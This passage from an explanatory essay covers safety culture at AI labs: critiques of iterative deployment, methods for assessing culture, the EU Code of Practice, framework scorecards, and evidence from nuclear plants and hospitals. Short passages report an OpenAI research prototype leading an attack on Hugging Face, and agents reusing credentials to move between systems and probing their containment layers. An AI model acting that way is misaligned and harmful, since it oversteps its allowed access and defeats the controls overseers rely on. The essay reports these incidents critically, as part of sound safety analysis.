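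Iterative deployment has defenders, and Barkett and colleagues mention an old dilemma that supports them. A technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, but they understand its effects only after using it widely. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, called the approach a massive success and argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry learned this by deploying it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who regretted helping to spread the idea, replied that it is reasonable to release a product to learn things that can only be learned from experience. But releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about gets it out sooner and doesn't help the company learn faster.

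People deciding whether to release a model can use Brundage's distinction to ask what they would learn from the release that they could not learn beforehand. The distinction fits the Hugging Face incident less neatly. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the incident is poor evidence that deployment teaches companies what they need to know, and imperfect evidence for Robinson's complaint about releasing too early. It better supports his broader point, since staff saw a fault, repaired the part that had broken, and carried on.

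Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's safety culture is broken, but thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence, though it would suit the AI systems of six months ago. His view deserves to be taken seriously for a technical reason. If three layers of protection each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Unlike a reactor, an agent may search for gaps in its containment and use what it finds behind one layer to get through the next. The failures are then not independent, and the one-in-a-million figure does not hold. In July, agents repeatedly used credentials from one system to get into another.

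Robinson had anticipated part of this objection. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he called alignment a science problem because nobody yet knows how to do it, no matter how much money a company spends. His second demand is that companies wait for that science before they build much more capable systems. This is a far bigger demand than hiring people from airports and nuclear plants, and Mowshowitz gives him too little credit for it.

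## Assessing a group's safety culture

David Robinson and OpenAI's spokesperson described the company's culture in opposite terms, and outsiders can do little to check either account. Someone with access to a group can survey its members, interview them, watch them work, and read its documents and records of past decisions. Each of these sources can be misleading in a different way, so nuclear assessors combine several.

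### Four sources and what they miss

Suppose a laboratory requires a second researcher to check and sign the settings of every large training run, and an assessor wants to know whether the check helps.

She starts with an anonymous survey, in which 90% of those who reply agree that their colleagues take the check seriously. A survey takes little effort and reaches people who wouldn't speak up in a meeting. But it measures only climate, and some people give the answer they think their supervisor wants. Missing replies can also skew the result. If 12 of 20 members reply and average 4.2 out of 5, and the other 8 would have averaged 2.5, the true average is about 3.5.

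Interviews can reveal problems that an assessor would not have thought to ask about in a survey. A student might say, for example, that she usually signs off without opening the settings file because its author knows more than she does. But interviews take time, and people may hold back if a colleague could recognise their words in the report. Watching a launch meeting shows who speaks and who gets interrupted, but people behave better in front of a visitor, and there may be nothing dangerous to discuss that week.

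The documents include a clear written rule and a signed form for each of the last 46 runs. The assessor learns much less from this complete file than she would have from a missing rule, because a student who never opened the settings would have produced the same form.

Records of past decisions provide stronger evidence. The laboratory's software logged when each author asked for a signature and when it arrived, and in 31 of the 46 cases the gap was under a minute. People keep such records for other purposes, so they rarely tidy them up for an assessor. But the records don't show when a researcher noticed something odd and decided not to mention it. Counts of reported errors also need careful interpretation, since they can rise as a culture improves.

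The assessor would have concluded from the survey and the forms alone that the check worked. Her most useful finding is the contradiction between the sources, which is where Schein advised people to look for a group's assumptions.

### The IAEA's method, step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency set out a method for assessing one's own safety culture in a 2016 guide for nuclear organisations. In outline, it works like this:

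1. **Prepare the organisation.** Senior managers learn what the assessment involves and commit themselves to hearing the results before anyone collects data.
2. **Form a team.** Its members come from different departments and levels, with help from someone trained in the behavioural sciences.
3. **Collect evidence in five ways.** The team reviews documents, runs a questionnaire, interviews individuals, holds group discussions and observes people at work.
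4. **Describe the culture.** The team first analyses the results of each method separately, then looks for themes that recur and for contradictions.
5. **Judge it.** Only now does the team compare its description with the agency's account of a strong safety culture.
6. **Report and act.** The team tells staff as well as managers what it found, managers agree on changes, and someone checks later whether they worked.

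Separating steps 4 and 5 is the least obvious part of the method and probably the most valuable. An assessor who starts from a list of desirable traits tends to learn only whether each trait is present. In the laboratory, she would record that the second signature is sometimes a formality and recommend a longer form. If she first tries to describe what signing means to the people who do it, she may learn that questioning a colleague's settings looks like an accusation of carelessness. A longer form would not help with that, but the supervisor could ask every signer to name one setting they would have chosen differently, so that raising questions becomes part of the job.

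The method suits a plant with hundreds of employees and can take months. Team members from inside the organisation share many of its assumptions and may not notice the ones that matter most, so the IAEA also offers assessments by outside specialists.

A six-person lab could ask a colleague from another group to spend two days assessing its safety culture. She could interview everyone, sit in on one meeting, and trace the last ten launches from first request to final decision. She should rely less on a survey, because in a group that small everyone can guess who gave the single low score.

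### Questions for a machine-learning group

Survey questions work better when they concern things that have happened to the person answering. Almost everyone agrees that safety is important, so that question separates nobody. In a group that trains models, members could rate statements like these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- In the last three months I had enough time to run the planned safety tests before each deadline.
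- If I paused a training run and it turned out to be a false alarm, nobody would hold it against me.
- When I report strange behaviour in a model, I hear what was decided and why.
- I know whom to call if a run goes wrong on a Saturday night.
- People here sometimes switch off a filter or monitor to get a job finished.
- A safety review has changed something I was working on.

The statement about filters describes something bad, so the assessor reverses its scores by subtracting each answer from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. Including a few such statements also helps her spot people who ticked the same box all the way down. She averages each person's scores on related statements, then averages those results across the team. She should also look at the scores for single statements, because a team that trusts its supervisor but has no time for tests needs a different remedy from one that has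 time but doesn't trust its supervisor.

### Measuring whether a team agrees

A team average means little if the members disagree. Safety climate is supposed to be something they share, so before using the average an assessor should check that they do. In 1984 the organisational psychologists Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed an index of within-group agreement that researchers still use:

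agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. To calculate it, the assessor subtracts the average from each answer, squares the differences, adds them up and divides by one less than the number of people. If people were equally likely to pick any of k options, the variance would be (k² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The index is 1 when everybody gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. Assessors set negative values to 0.

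Two teams of eight rate the statement about pausing a training run:

| | Answers | Average | Sum of squared differences | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 | 1 − 0.29 ÷ 2 = 0.86 |
| Team B | 5, 5, 5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 ÷ 7 = 2.57 | 1 − 2.57 ÷ 2 = −0.29, set to 0 |

A manager who saw only the averages would think the teams were equally healthy. Team A has a shared climate, with agreement well above the 0.7 that researchers often treat as sufficient. Team B has no shared climate, because six of its members feel almost entirely safe pausing a run and two feel they would be punished for it. If those two are the ones who watch the monitors at night, the team has a serious problem that its average of 4 doesn't show. The assessor should find out what divides the members without trying to identify who gave the low scores.

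High agreement doesn't necessarily indicate a good safety culture. A team in which everyone answers 1 gets a perfect index, and so does a frightened team in which everyone answers 5. The benchmark of 2 also tends to inflate the index, because people who answer without thinking seldom use the whole scale. If they chose at random among only 3, 4 and 5, the variance would be 0.67, and team A's index would fall to 0.57. An assessor who reports the index should therefore say what she assumed about random answers. These calculations don't show whether groups with better scores have fewer accidents.

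### Risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice

Assessing safety culture now has a place in the regulation of developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that it published in July 2025, commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take steps to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale harms particular to the most advanced models) do so in a "reasoned and balanced" way. The table pairs the measure's seven example indicators with evidence that an assessor might request.

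| Indicator in the Code | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Whether engineers can say what the framework requires in their own work |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes of a meeting where somebody did, and what happened next |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Who decides the safety testers' bonuses and promotions |
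| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the spread of answers |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A sample of reports followed through to a decision |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the date of the last reminder |
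| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose well-founded information about systemic risks | What happened to the careers of people who did |

This list is sensible and draws on all four kinds of evidence, but it has less legal force than the neighbouring measure on responsibilities. Its indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory can choose among them. Under the responsibilities measure, the Commission presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure if it meets every item on a list, such as having an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. The drafters may have had good reason for the difference, since a regulator can verify that a company has appointed someone much more easily than that staff feel free to disagree with that person.

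A separate measure in the Code has a signatory's management oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to those responsible for managing systemic risk. Including access to information is useful, since the leaders of OpenAI's incident response in July lacked it.

The separation is harder to keep up in practice, because an assessor with little evidence about culture can easily end up counting staff instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies' published policies with the Code's governance measures. Its culture entry for the Chinese developer Z.ai consisted of the names of the company's safety teams and an estimate of 20 to 30 full-time technical staff. Anthropic's entry listed its safety research teams and its anonymous reporting channels. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute noted that their frameworks mentioned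 no internal reporting or protection from retaliation.

### Who has signed, and who can enforce it

By August 2025 the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

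These penalties apply to breaches of the Act's duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act does not explicitly require a healthy risk culture, so a regulator would probably raise culture as part of a case about something else, such as a company ignoring its own test results.

The Code may help most by giving the regulator access to records that outside assessors usually lack. Signatories agree to document the key decisions in their risk management and the reasons for some of their choices, so that they can show the Commission's AI Office on request that they follow the Code. The office needs enough staff to read these records, and the chairs who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these rules. The rules almost certainly don't cover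 a university laboratory, but its head could still use the list of indicators.

### Twelve companies' frameworks

Outsiders without such access mostly grade what companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the documents in which twelve companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They applied 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

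Companies received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the criterion, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" earned less than those worded as "we will". One researcher first scored governance and another first scored the other three areas, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

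Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision for each criterion from any of the frameworks would have scored 54% overall. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better governance would come largely from adopting existing practices, but that some methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented.

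Three of the governance criteria concerned culture: the tone that leaders set, risk awareness in daily work (which the researchers call risk culture), and whether staff can speak up. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and risk-aware habits in everyday work. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI also got 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Neither the training nor the possible survey is much evidence of how a company would act if a safety test failed the day before a launch.

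Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on speaking up, with 90% each. Both promised anonymous reporting. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. OpenAI scored 25%, although it had published its full whistleblowing policy. The researchers read only the frameworks, and OpenAI's contained no promise not to retaliate. A low score may therefore mean that a company put its rules in another document.

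A high score can make a company look more careful than it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They say they assess only whether commitments are present, not whether companies keep them or design them well. Grading the text is still worthwhile because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

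### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The summer edition, still the latest listed on the institute's website in early December, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence, which included safety frameworks, test results, news of incidents and questionnaire replies. They graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

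Nobody did well. Anthropic came first with C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Frameworks, overall | Frameworks, governance | Index, overall | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
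| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second on governance but rank the other three in opposite orders. The gaps in the framework scores are small, so the reversal does not prove much, but xAI's case shows why it happened. xAI had written several respectable paragraphs about risk. The institute's panel also considered what supported them, and according to the report, there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Signing the Code is no better a guide, since Mistral signed all of it and came last in the Index, while Meta refused and came fourth.

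One of the Index's governance indicators covers reporting culture and each company's record with whistleblowers. That record can reveal problems that a written policy does not. For example, the Index calls the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

Even so, the Index is a weak measure of culture. Its questionnaire goes to companies rather than their employees, and only five of the nine answered it. Some indicators have little to do with how people behave at work, such as those that give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute also keeps the individual grades confidential, so, as with team B's average, readers can't tell whether a score of 2.0, or C,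 came from seven reviewers who all gave a C or from a panel split between As and Fs.

A deeper limit is that only an assessor inside a company can find out whether its staff act on warning signs. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about a week after OpenAI's staff saw an early warning sign of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well have had the best public evidence of testing, but the panel could not have known about the warning sign or whether staff acted on it.

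The Index is better at tracking public promises. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have established a durable alternative. Commitments are easy to compare across editions, and removing one shows the public at least something about a company's priorities.

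### Symbolic compliance

Companies can also use any published scoring system to learn how to raise their scores. A company at the median could go from 18% to 54% in a week by copying the best clauses from its competitors' frameworks, without changing how anyone works. If it then maintained the paperwork but kept working as before, that would be symbolic compliance.

Kroll and colleagues count going through the motions of managing risk among the cultural hazards that precede disasters. They draw on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who studied how organisations come to carry out checks for their own sake. People perform the checks because someone rewards them for doing so, and the checks lose their connection to any actual danger. This can happen without bad faith, as when a reviewer completes many reviews because their manager counts them.

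The clearest sign is a review that never changes a decision, as when NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint before Challenger. Other signs are easier to find in a small group's files:

- The safety assessment has a later date than the announcement of the release.
- Several models have the same limitations section, word for word.
- Everyone who asks for an exemption gets one.
- The group closes an incident by reminding people of the rule they broke.
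- The person who fills in a form can't name anyone who uses it.

None of these proves much alone. A review may change nothing because nothing was wrong, and whether that is suspicious depends on how common problems are. Suppose a laboratory has reviewed 30 releases and altered none. If about one release in 40 has a fault serious enough to stop it, there is a 47% chance that even a perfect review would have found nothing to change (0.975³⁰). If one in five needs some correction, which seems more realistic for research code written against a deadline, the chance is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). The assessor should also look at earlier drafts, because teams that expect a tough review often fix problems beforehand, and the review can then have a large effect without altering any release.

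Kroll and colleagues describe much current auditing and documentation of models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". That is mostly a fair description of what researchers have demonstrated, but a dull routine can still prevent harm. Pilots find nothing wrong on most flights when they run through a checklist, but airlines keep the checklist because people died when crews skipped a step. A routine is probably of some use if the people who carry it out can explain which harm it should prevent, and how.

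Leaders who know these signs can also hide them. A review board worried about its record could demand a small wording change to every release, and would then appear to influence them all. An assessor should therefore ask how much delay or extra work each change caused. A review that delayed a paper by a month, or made a team repeat an expensive run, is hard to dismiss as being for show.

She can also test the review directly. With permission from the head of the laboratory, she adds a known fault to a planned run, such as an evaluation set that overlaps with the training data, and sees whether the second researcher signs the form. The run must stop before the fault can do harm, and anyone who misses it should face no penalty, or the group will learn mainly to distrust assessors. One missed fault could be bad luck, but if signers miss four out of five, the laboratory's 46 signed forms are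 weak evidence that its runs were properly checked.

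## Evidence from other industries and from laboratories

If an assessor finds that a laboratory's launch checks are a formality, the head of the laboratory may reasonably ask whether fixing them would prevent any accidents. Factories, hospitals, oil platforms and nuclear plants have counted accidents for decades. Researchers in these industries have studied whether groups with a better safety climate have fewer accidents, and whether improving the climate reduces them. They know much more about the first question, because surveys take far less effort than experiments.

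### Climate surveys and accident counts

Several research teams have carried out meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, here a correlation between safety climate and accidents. Correlations run from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and a negative correlation means groups with a better safety climate tend to have fewer accidents. Researchers usually adjust the correlation away from zero to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

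In 2006 the psychologist Sharon Clarke separated studies that counted accidents before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. The corrected correlation between survey scores and accidents was −0.22 across 25 studies of earlier accidents and about −0.35 across six studies of later ones (reported in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*).

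*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 90 studies. It distinguished safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment or warning a colleague, from accidents and injuries. It also distinguished one person's view of the safety climate from a view shared by a whole group.

| Compared with climate | Level | Results combined | Sample | Corrected correlation |
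|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | Individual | 31 | 15,327 people | 0.49 |
| Safe behaviour | Group | 10 | 598 groups | 0.51 |
| Accidents and injuries | Individual | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Accidents and injuries | Group | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 |

The correlations with behaviour are the largest, but they are weaker evidence than they look. In 30 of the 31 individual results, people described their own behaviour. Someone who wants to please her employer, or who is in a good mood, may rate both the company and herself highly. Safe behaviour was also only weakly correlated with fewer accidents and injuries (−0.31 across six studies).

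The same objection is weaker against the injury figures. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 in groups whose injuries came from medical or official records, and −0.21 where workers reported their own injuries. Only two results relied on workers' reports, so the difference could easily be chance, but self-reporting clearly doesn't produce the link.

The correlation between safety climate and injuries is much stronger for groups than for individuals. One explanation is that people act on a climate more consistently when their colleagues see it the same way. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, prefer an explanation of this kind, but also mention that most individuals have no injuries in a given year, which leaves little to predict, whereas group totals vary more. On either explanation, one researcher's survey answers are a very weak predictor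 of whether she will have an accident.

### What a correlation of −0.24 means

Beus and colleagues found a corrected correlation of −0.24 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries. If 100 workplaces were split evenly between better and worse climates, and evenly between many and few injuries, a correlation of this size would mean that 31 of the 50 workplaces with a worse climate had many injuries, compared with 19 of the 50 with a better one. These figures come from the usual conversion, which adds half the size of the correlation (12 percentage points) to 50% for one group and subtracts it for the other.

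This conversion slightly overstates the difference, because it treats the correlation as if researchers had calculated it after dividing the workplaces into halves. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, the same correlation gives about 58% and 42%. The square of the correlation is about 0.06, so climate accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in injuries. That could be valuable if the injuries are serious, but it would not let an assessor predict which laboratory will have the next accident.

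The correlation also varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that its true value could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the study. A correlation of −0.65 would mean that groups with better scores usually had noticeably fewer injuries, while 0.18 would mean that they tended to have slightly more.

### Accidents also shape the climate

A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm will probably think less of her employer's commitment to safety. If researchers count last year's injuries and then survey workers about safety climate, they may be measuring how injuries affect climate rather than how climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues found this problem in most of the research, since 42 of the 53 results they collected compared safety climate with injuries that had already happened.

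At group level, injuries correlated at −0.29 with later safety climate, and safety climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries. The samples were too small to establish which relationship is stronger. The most natural reading is that each affects the other, in which case a good survey result would partly reflect past luck in avoiding injuries.

Even when injuries are counted after the survey, something else could cause both the injuries and the poor scores. A foundry with worn-out machines will have injuries before and after the survey, and its workers will give it poor scores. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) sorts the likely sources of climate into features of the job and organisation, relationships such as that between worker and supervisor, and personal traits. Several of these could also cause injuries directly.

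Some questionnaires include questions about how dangerous the job is, which makes the problem worse. Firefighters can have an excellent safety climate and still say their work is dangerous. Beus and colleagues asked specialists to check each questionnaire for questions unrelated to policies, procedures or practices. Half of the questionnaires with such questions had some about the danger of the work. The more unrelated material a questionnaire contained, the more strongly its scores were related to past injuries. The studies of later injuries mostly used questionnaires with less of this material, so there is more reason to trust them. An assessor in a machine-learning group should avoid asking whether a project feels risky, since a team that tests hacking ability ought to say yes.

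Workers' belief that managers were committed to safety was the part of safety climate that most reliably predicted injuries. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and only for this part did the plausible range across settings exclude zero. Higher ratings of safety procedures and safety communication were associated with more injuries, though each result came from only four studies. A group leader who can ask only a few questions should therefore ask members about her own conduct before asking about safety procedures.

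Surveys also seem to go out of date. The link between survey results and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. In a laboratory where a third of the members leave each year, some of the answers to last year's survey came from people who have since left.

Under-reporting could also make the link between safety climate and injuries look weaker or stronger than it is. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that workers may not report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If people in a good climate report more of their injuries, as Edmondson's hospital study suggests, the true link is stronger than the recorded one. But workers who are afraid may hide their injuries and also say in the survey that everything is fine, which would exaggerate the link.

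Studies that follow the same workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, who found that group climate predicted workers' motivation, which in turn affected their behaviour. Behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate did not. That fits the idea that climate affects accidents through several steps and that its effect weakens at each one. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

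### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to compare culture with the safety of a technology rather than that of individual workers. In the summer of 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating. It invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, of whom 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The questions covered topics such as management's commitment, willingness to raise concerns and whether staff had a questioning attitude.

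The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance for 2010 and for 2011. The measures included emergency reactor shutdowns, impurities in the plant's water systems, faults found by government inspectors, and staff complaints to the regulator. Sites with better overall scores did significantly better on six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, so 13 is impressive even allowing for some overlap between the measures.

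| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Faults in finding and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Accidents that kept staff from normal work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score was significantly related to the first three measures in both years. Shutdowns and impurities are the most persuasive evidence, because instruments record them. Inspectors' findings are less independent, because an inspector who already thinks a plant has a poor culture may look harder for faults there and be quicker to blame them on its staff.

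Complaints to the regulator were more common where staff saw less of a questioning attitude around them. A rise in internal reports can be a good sign, but an employee who complains to the regulator may have given up on her managers.

Morrow and colleagues also used all nine parts of the survey together, and report that these accounted for 23–52% of the variation in most measures in 2010. These are the study's most striking percentages, but they need caution because nine predictors will fit 63 sites fairly well by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the range to 10–43%. For 2011, the corrected figure is 39% for complaints, 15% for impurities and 11% or less for everything else.

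The researchers said that a single survey cannot prove cause and effect. Two of them worked for the nuclear regulator and one for the industry's institute. Both organisations had promoted safety culture for years, but the researchers published the weak results alongside the strong ones. They also warned that, even within one industry in one country, the relationship depends heavily on how and when researchers measure safety culture and safety performance.

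### Small injuries and rare disasters

Staff injuries were the only measure with no significant relationship to the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that injuries may be less relevant to a nuclear site's culture than other measures. Injuries may also have been too rare for a relationship to show clearly. The average rate was 0.10 accidents per 200,000 hours of work, or about one a year at a site with 1,000 full-time staff, and chance has a large effect on numbers that small. The 2011 correlation only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

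The larger worry is that most of the research concerns cuts, falls and strained backs, while people adopted the idea of safety culture to prevent disasters. Injuries and disasters can have different causes, so measures that reduce injuries, such as handrails, won't necessarily prevent disasters. In 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had relied on injury rates to judge safety and had mistaken a falling rate for evidence that its equipment and processes were under control.

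Disasters are too rare to study in the same way. If each nuclear site had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, 63 sites would have one about every 16 years. Researchers would need centuries to compare sites with strong and weak cultures. Investigators have blamed poor safety culture for disasters including Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. But, as with Challenger, people studied these cases because they ended badly.

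Researchers can get closer to studying disasters by counting events that resemble their early stages. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, matched staff surveys at industrial sites with records of fires, explosions and chemical releases in the year before and the year after. Perceptions of good routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both periods, and to fires and explosions. Perceptions that the site corrected problems promptly and kept work from piling up were related to fires and releases. A group that trains models has similar maintenance problems, such as a backlog of unread security alerts.

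The nuclear measures are also closer to a disaster than a sprained wrist is, since an emergency shutdown means something unexpected has happened to the reactor. Together, the two studies give some reason to think that safety climate is related to how well people control dangerous technology, but any link to the rarest and worst events is still an inference.

### Trials with supervisors

Experiments can show whether improving the safety climate prevents accidents, because researchers decide which groups change. The best-known are by Dov Zohar, the Israeli psychologist who introduced the term "safety climate" in 1980. He thought workers judge how high a priority safety really is by what their immediate supervisor pays attention to, so he tried to change what supervisors talked about.

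In a trial that he published in 2002, interviewers at a maintenance centre for heavy equipment regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Supervisors in the experimental groups then received weekly feedback on how often these conversations concerned safety. Their managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety mattered. These supervisors began to talk about safety more, while those in the control groups did not change. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and the safety climate improved. Christian and colleagues list the trial as covering 33 work groups.

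In a randomised trial published in 2014, Zohar and Tal Polachek gave supervisors in the experimental group just two individual feedback sessions, based on workers' accounts of their latest conversation with the supervisor. Afterwards, workers reported a better climate and safer behaviour, and independent safety audits also gave higher scores. The audits matter because they didn't depend on workers' reports. Those reports call for caution, since workers in the control group also reported somewhat safer behaviour.

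A Danish team that included Zohar had more mixed results in 2010, when it coached construction foremen and gave them feedback every two weeks. Observers found safer conditions in both coached groups and no clear change in three control groups. The measured climate improved in only one of the coached groups, and only partly. Railings and walkways can evidently become safer before workers' opinions of safety improve, so the climate may not have caused the safer conditions.

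These trials are the strongest evidence that someone can improve safety by changing how a group behaves. But they were small, lasted only months, and measured minor injuries, audit results and visible hazards. Zohar helped to run all three, so trials by people with no stake in his theory would be more convincing. The method would suit a research group because it takes little effort. Once a week, a colleague could ask two students what their supervisor wanted to know in their last conversation. If the answers showed that she asked about results nine times out of ten and about failed safety tests once, she could change what she asked about by the following week.

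### Programmes in hospitals

Hospitals have tried harder than almost any other organisations to change their culture, but their experiments have usually been less careful. In a 2011 review for Cochrane, which is known for its strict assessments of medical evidence, researchers searched more than 4,000 records for studies of attempts to change organisational culture in health care. They found almost nothing that met their standards and could not say whether any method worked.

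Reviewers with looser standards found more studies and more positive results. In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of team training, visits to wards by senior managers, and programmes that combined several methods. In 29 of them, researchers reported some improvement in culture or patients' outcomes. Weaver's team still rated the evidence as weak, because most of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after the intervention.

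Before-and-after comparisons can make a useless programme look good. Suppose a hospital ward averages 8 serious errors a year, has 12 in a bad year, and starts a safety programme in response. It will probably have about 8 the next year even if the programme has no effect, and the programme will seem to have cut errors by a third. Studies with disappointing results may also go unpublished.

A famous programme to reduce infections in intensive care shows why comparison groups matter. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins and a programme to improve safety culture. Infections fell by about two-thirds within 18 months, according to a 2006 paper by Peter Pronovost and colleagues. English hospitals then copied the approach in stages. Infections fell there too, but they were already falling at a similar pace in units that had not yet started.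 The Michigan programme may well have saved lives, but the study's design could not show how much of the fall came from the checklist, the culture work or a wider trend.

The American hospital system for military veterans provides more encouraging evidence. It trained operating-room staff to hold briefings, use checklists and challenge one another about risks. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths after surgery fell by 18% in a year at 74 hospitals that had received the training, compared with 7% at 34 that had not. Hospitals did not join at random, so the early ones may have been better run. But the study measured deaths, which hospitals count reliably. The training also taught staff to speak up as part of specific routines rather than through a general campaign.

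Newer reviews mostly address related questions. *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (Syed-Yahya, Idris and Noblet, 2022) examined how climate relates to safety-related behaviour in several industries, including health care, but leaves open how much harm that behaviour prevents. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) drew 666 effects from 157 studies of safety training. Researchers have studied training much more than attempts to change a culture. But safety knowledge may not be enough to prevent injuries. Christian and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.61 with safe behaviour but only −0.11 with injuries. The second figure comes from three studies, and the true correlation could easily be zero.

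Programmes are also hard to compare because researchers often can't say which part of each one was supposed to work. PNNL, an American government laboratory, reviewed the literature for the nuclear regulator and called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures. Zohar's trials are useful partly because his explanation is specific. He expects fewer injuries only if supervisors' conversations change.

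### University laboratories

Academic chemists resemble machine-learning researchers more closely than reactor operators do, because they work in small groups with high turnover and pressure to publish. Three accidents in the United States made universities take comparisons with industry seriously.

- In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing a chemical that ignites in air into a syringe when it caught fire. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Inspectors had found people working in the laboratory without coats two months before.
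- In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound went off. The group had an informal limit of 100 milligrams, and he and a colleague had made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much.
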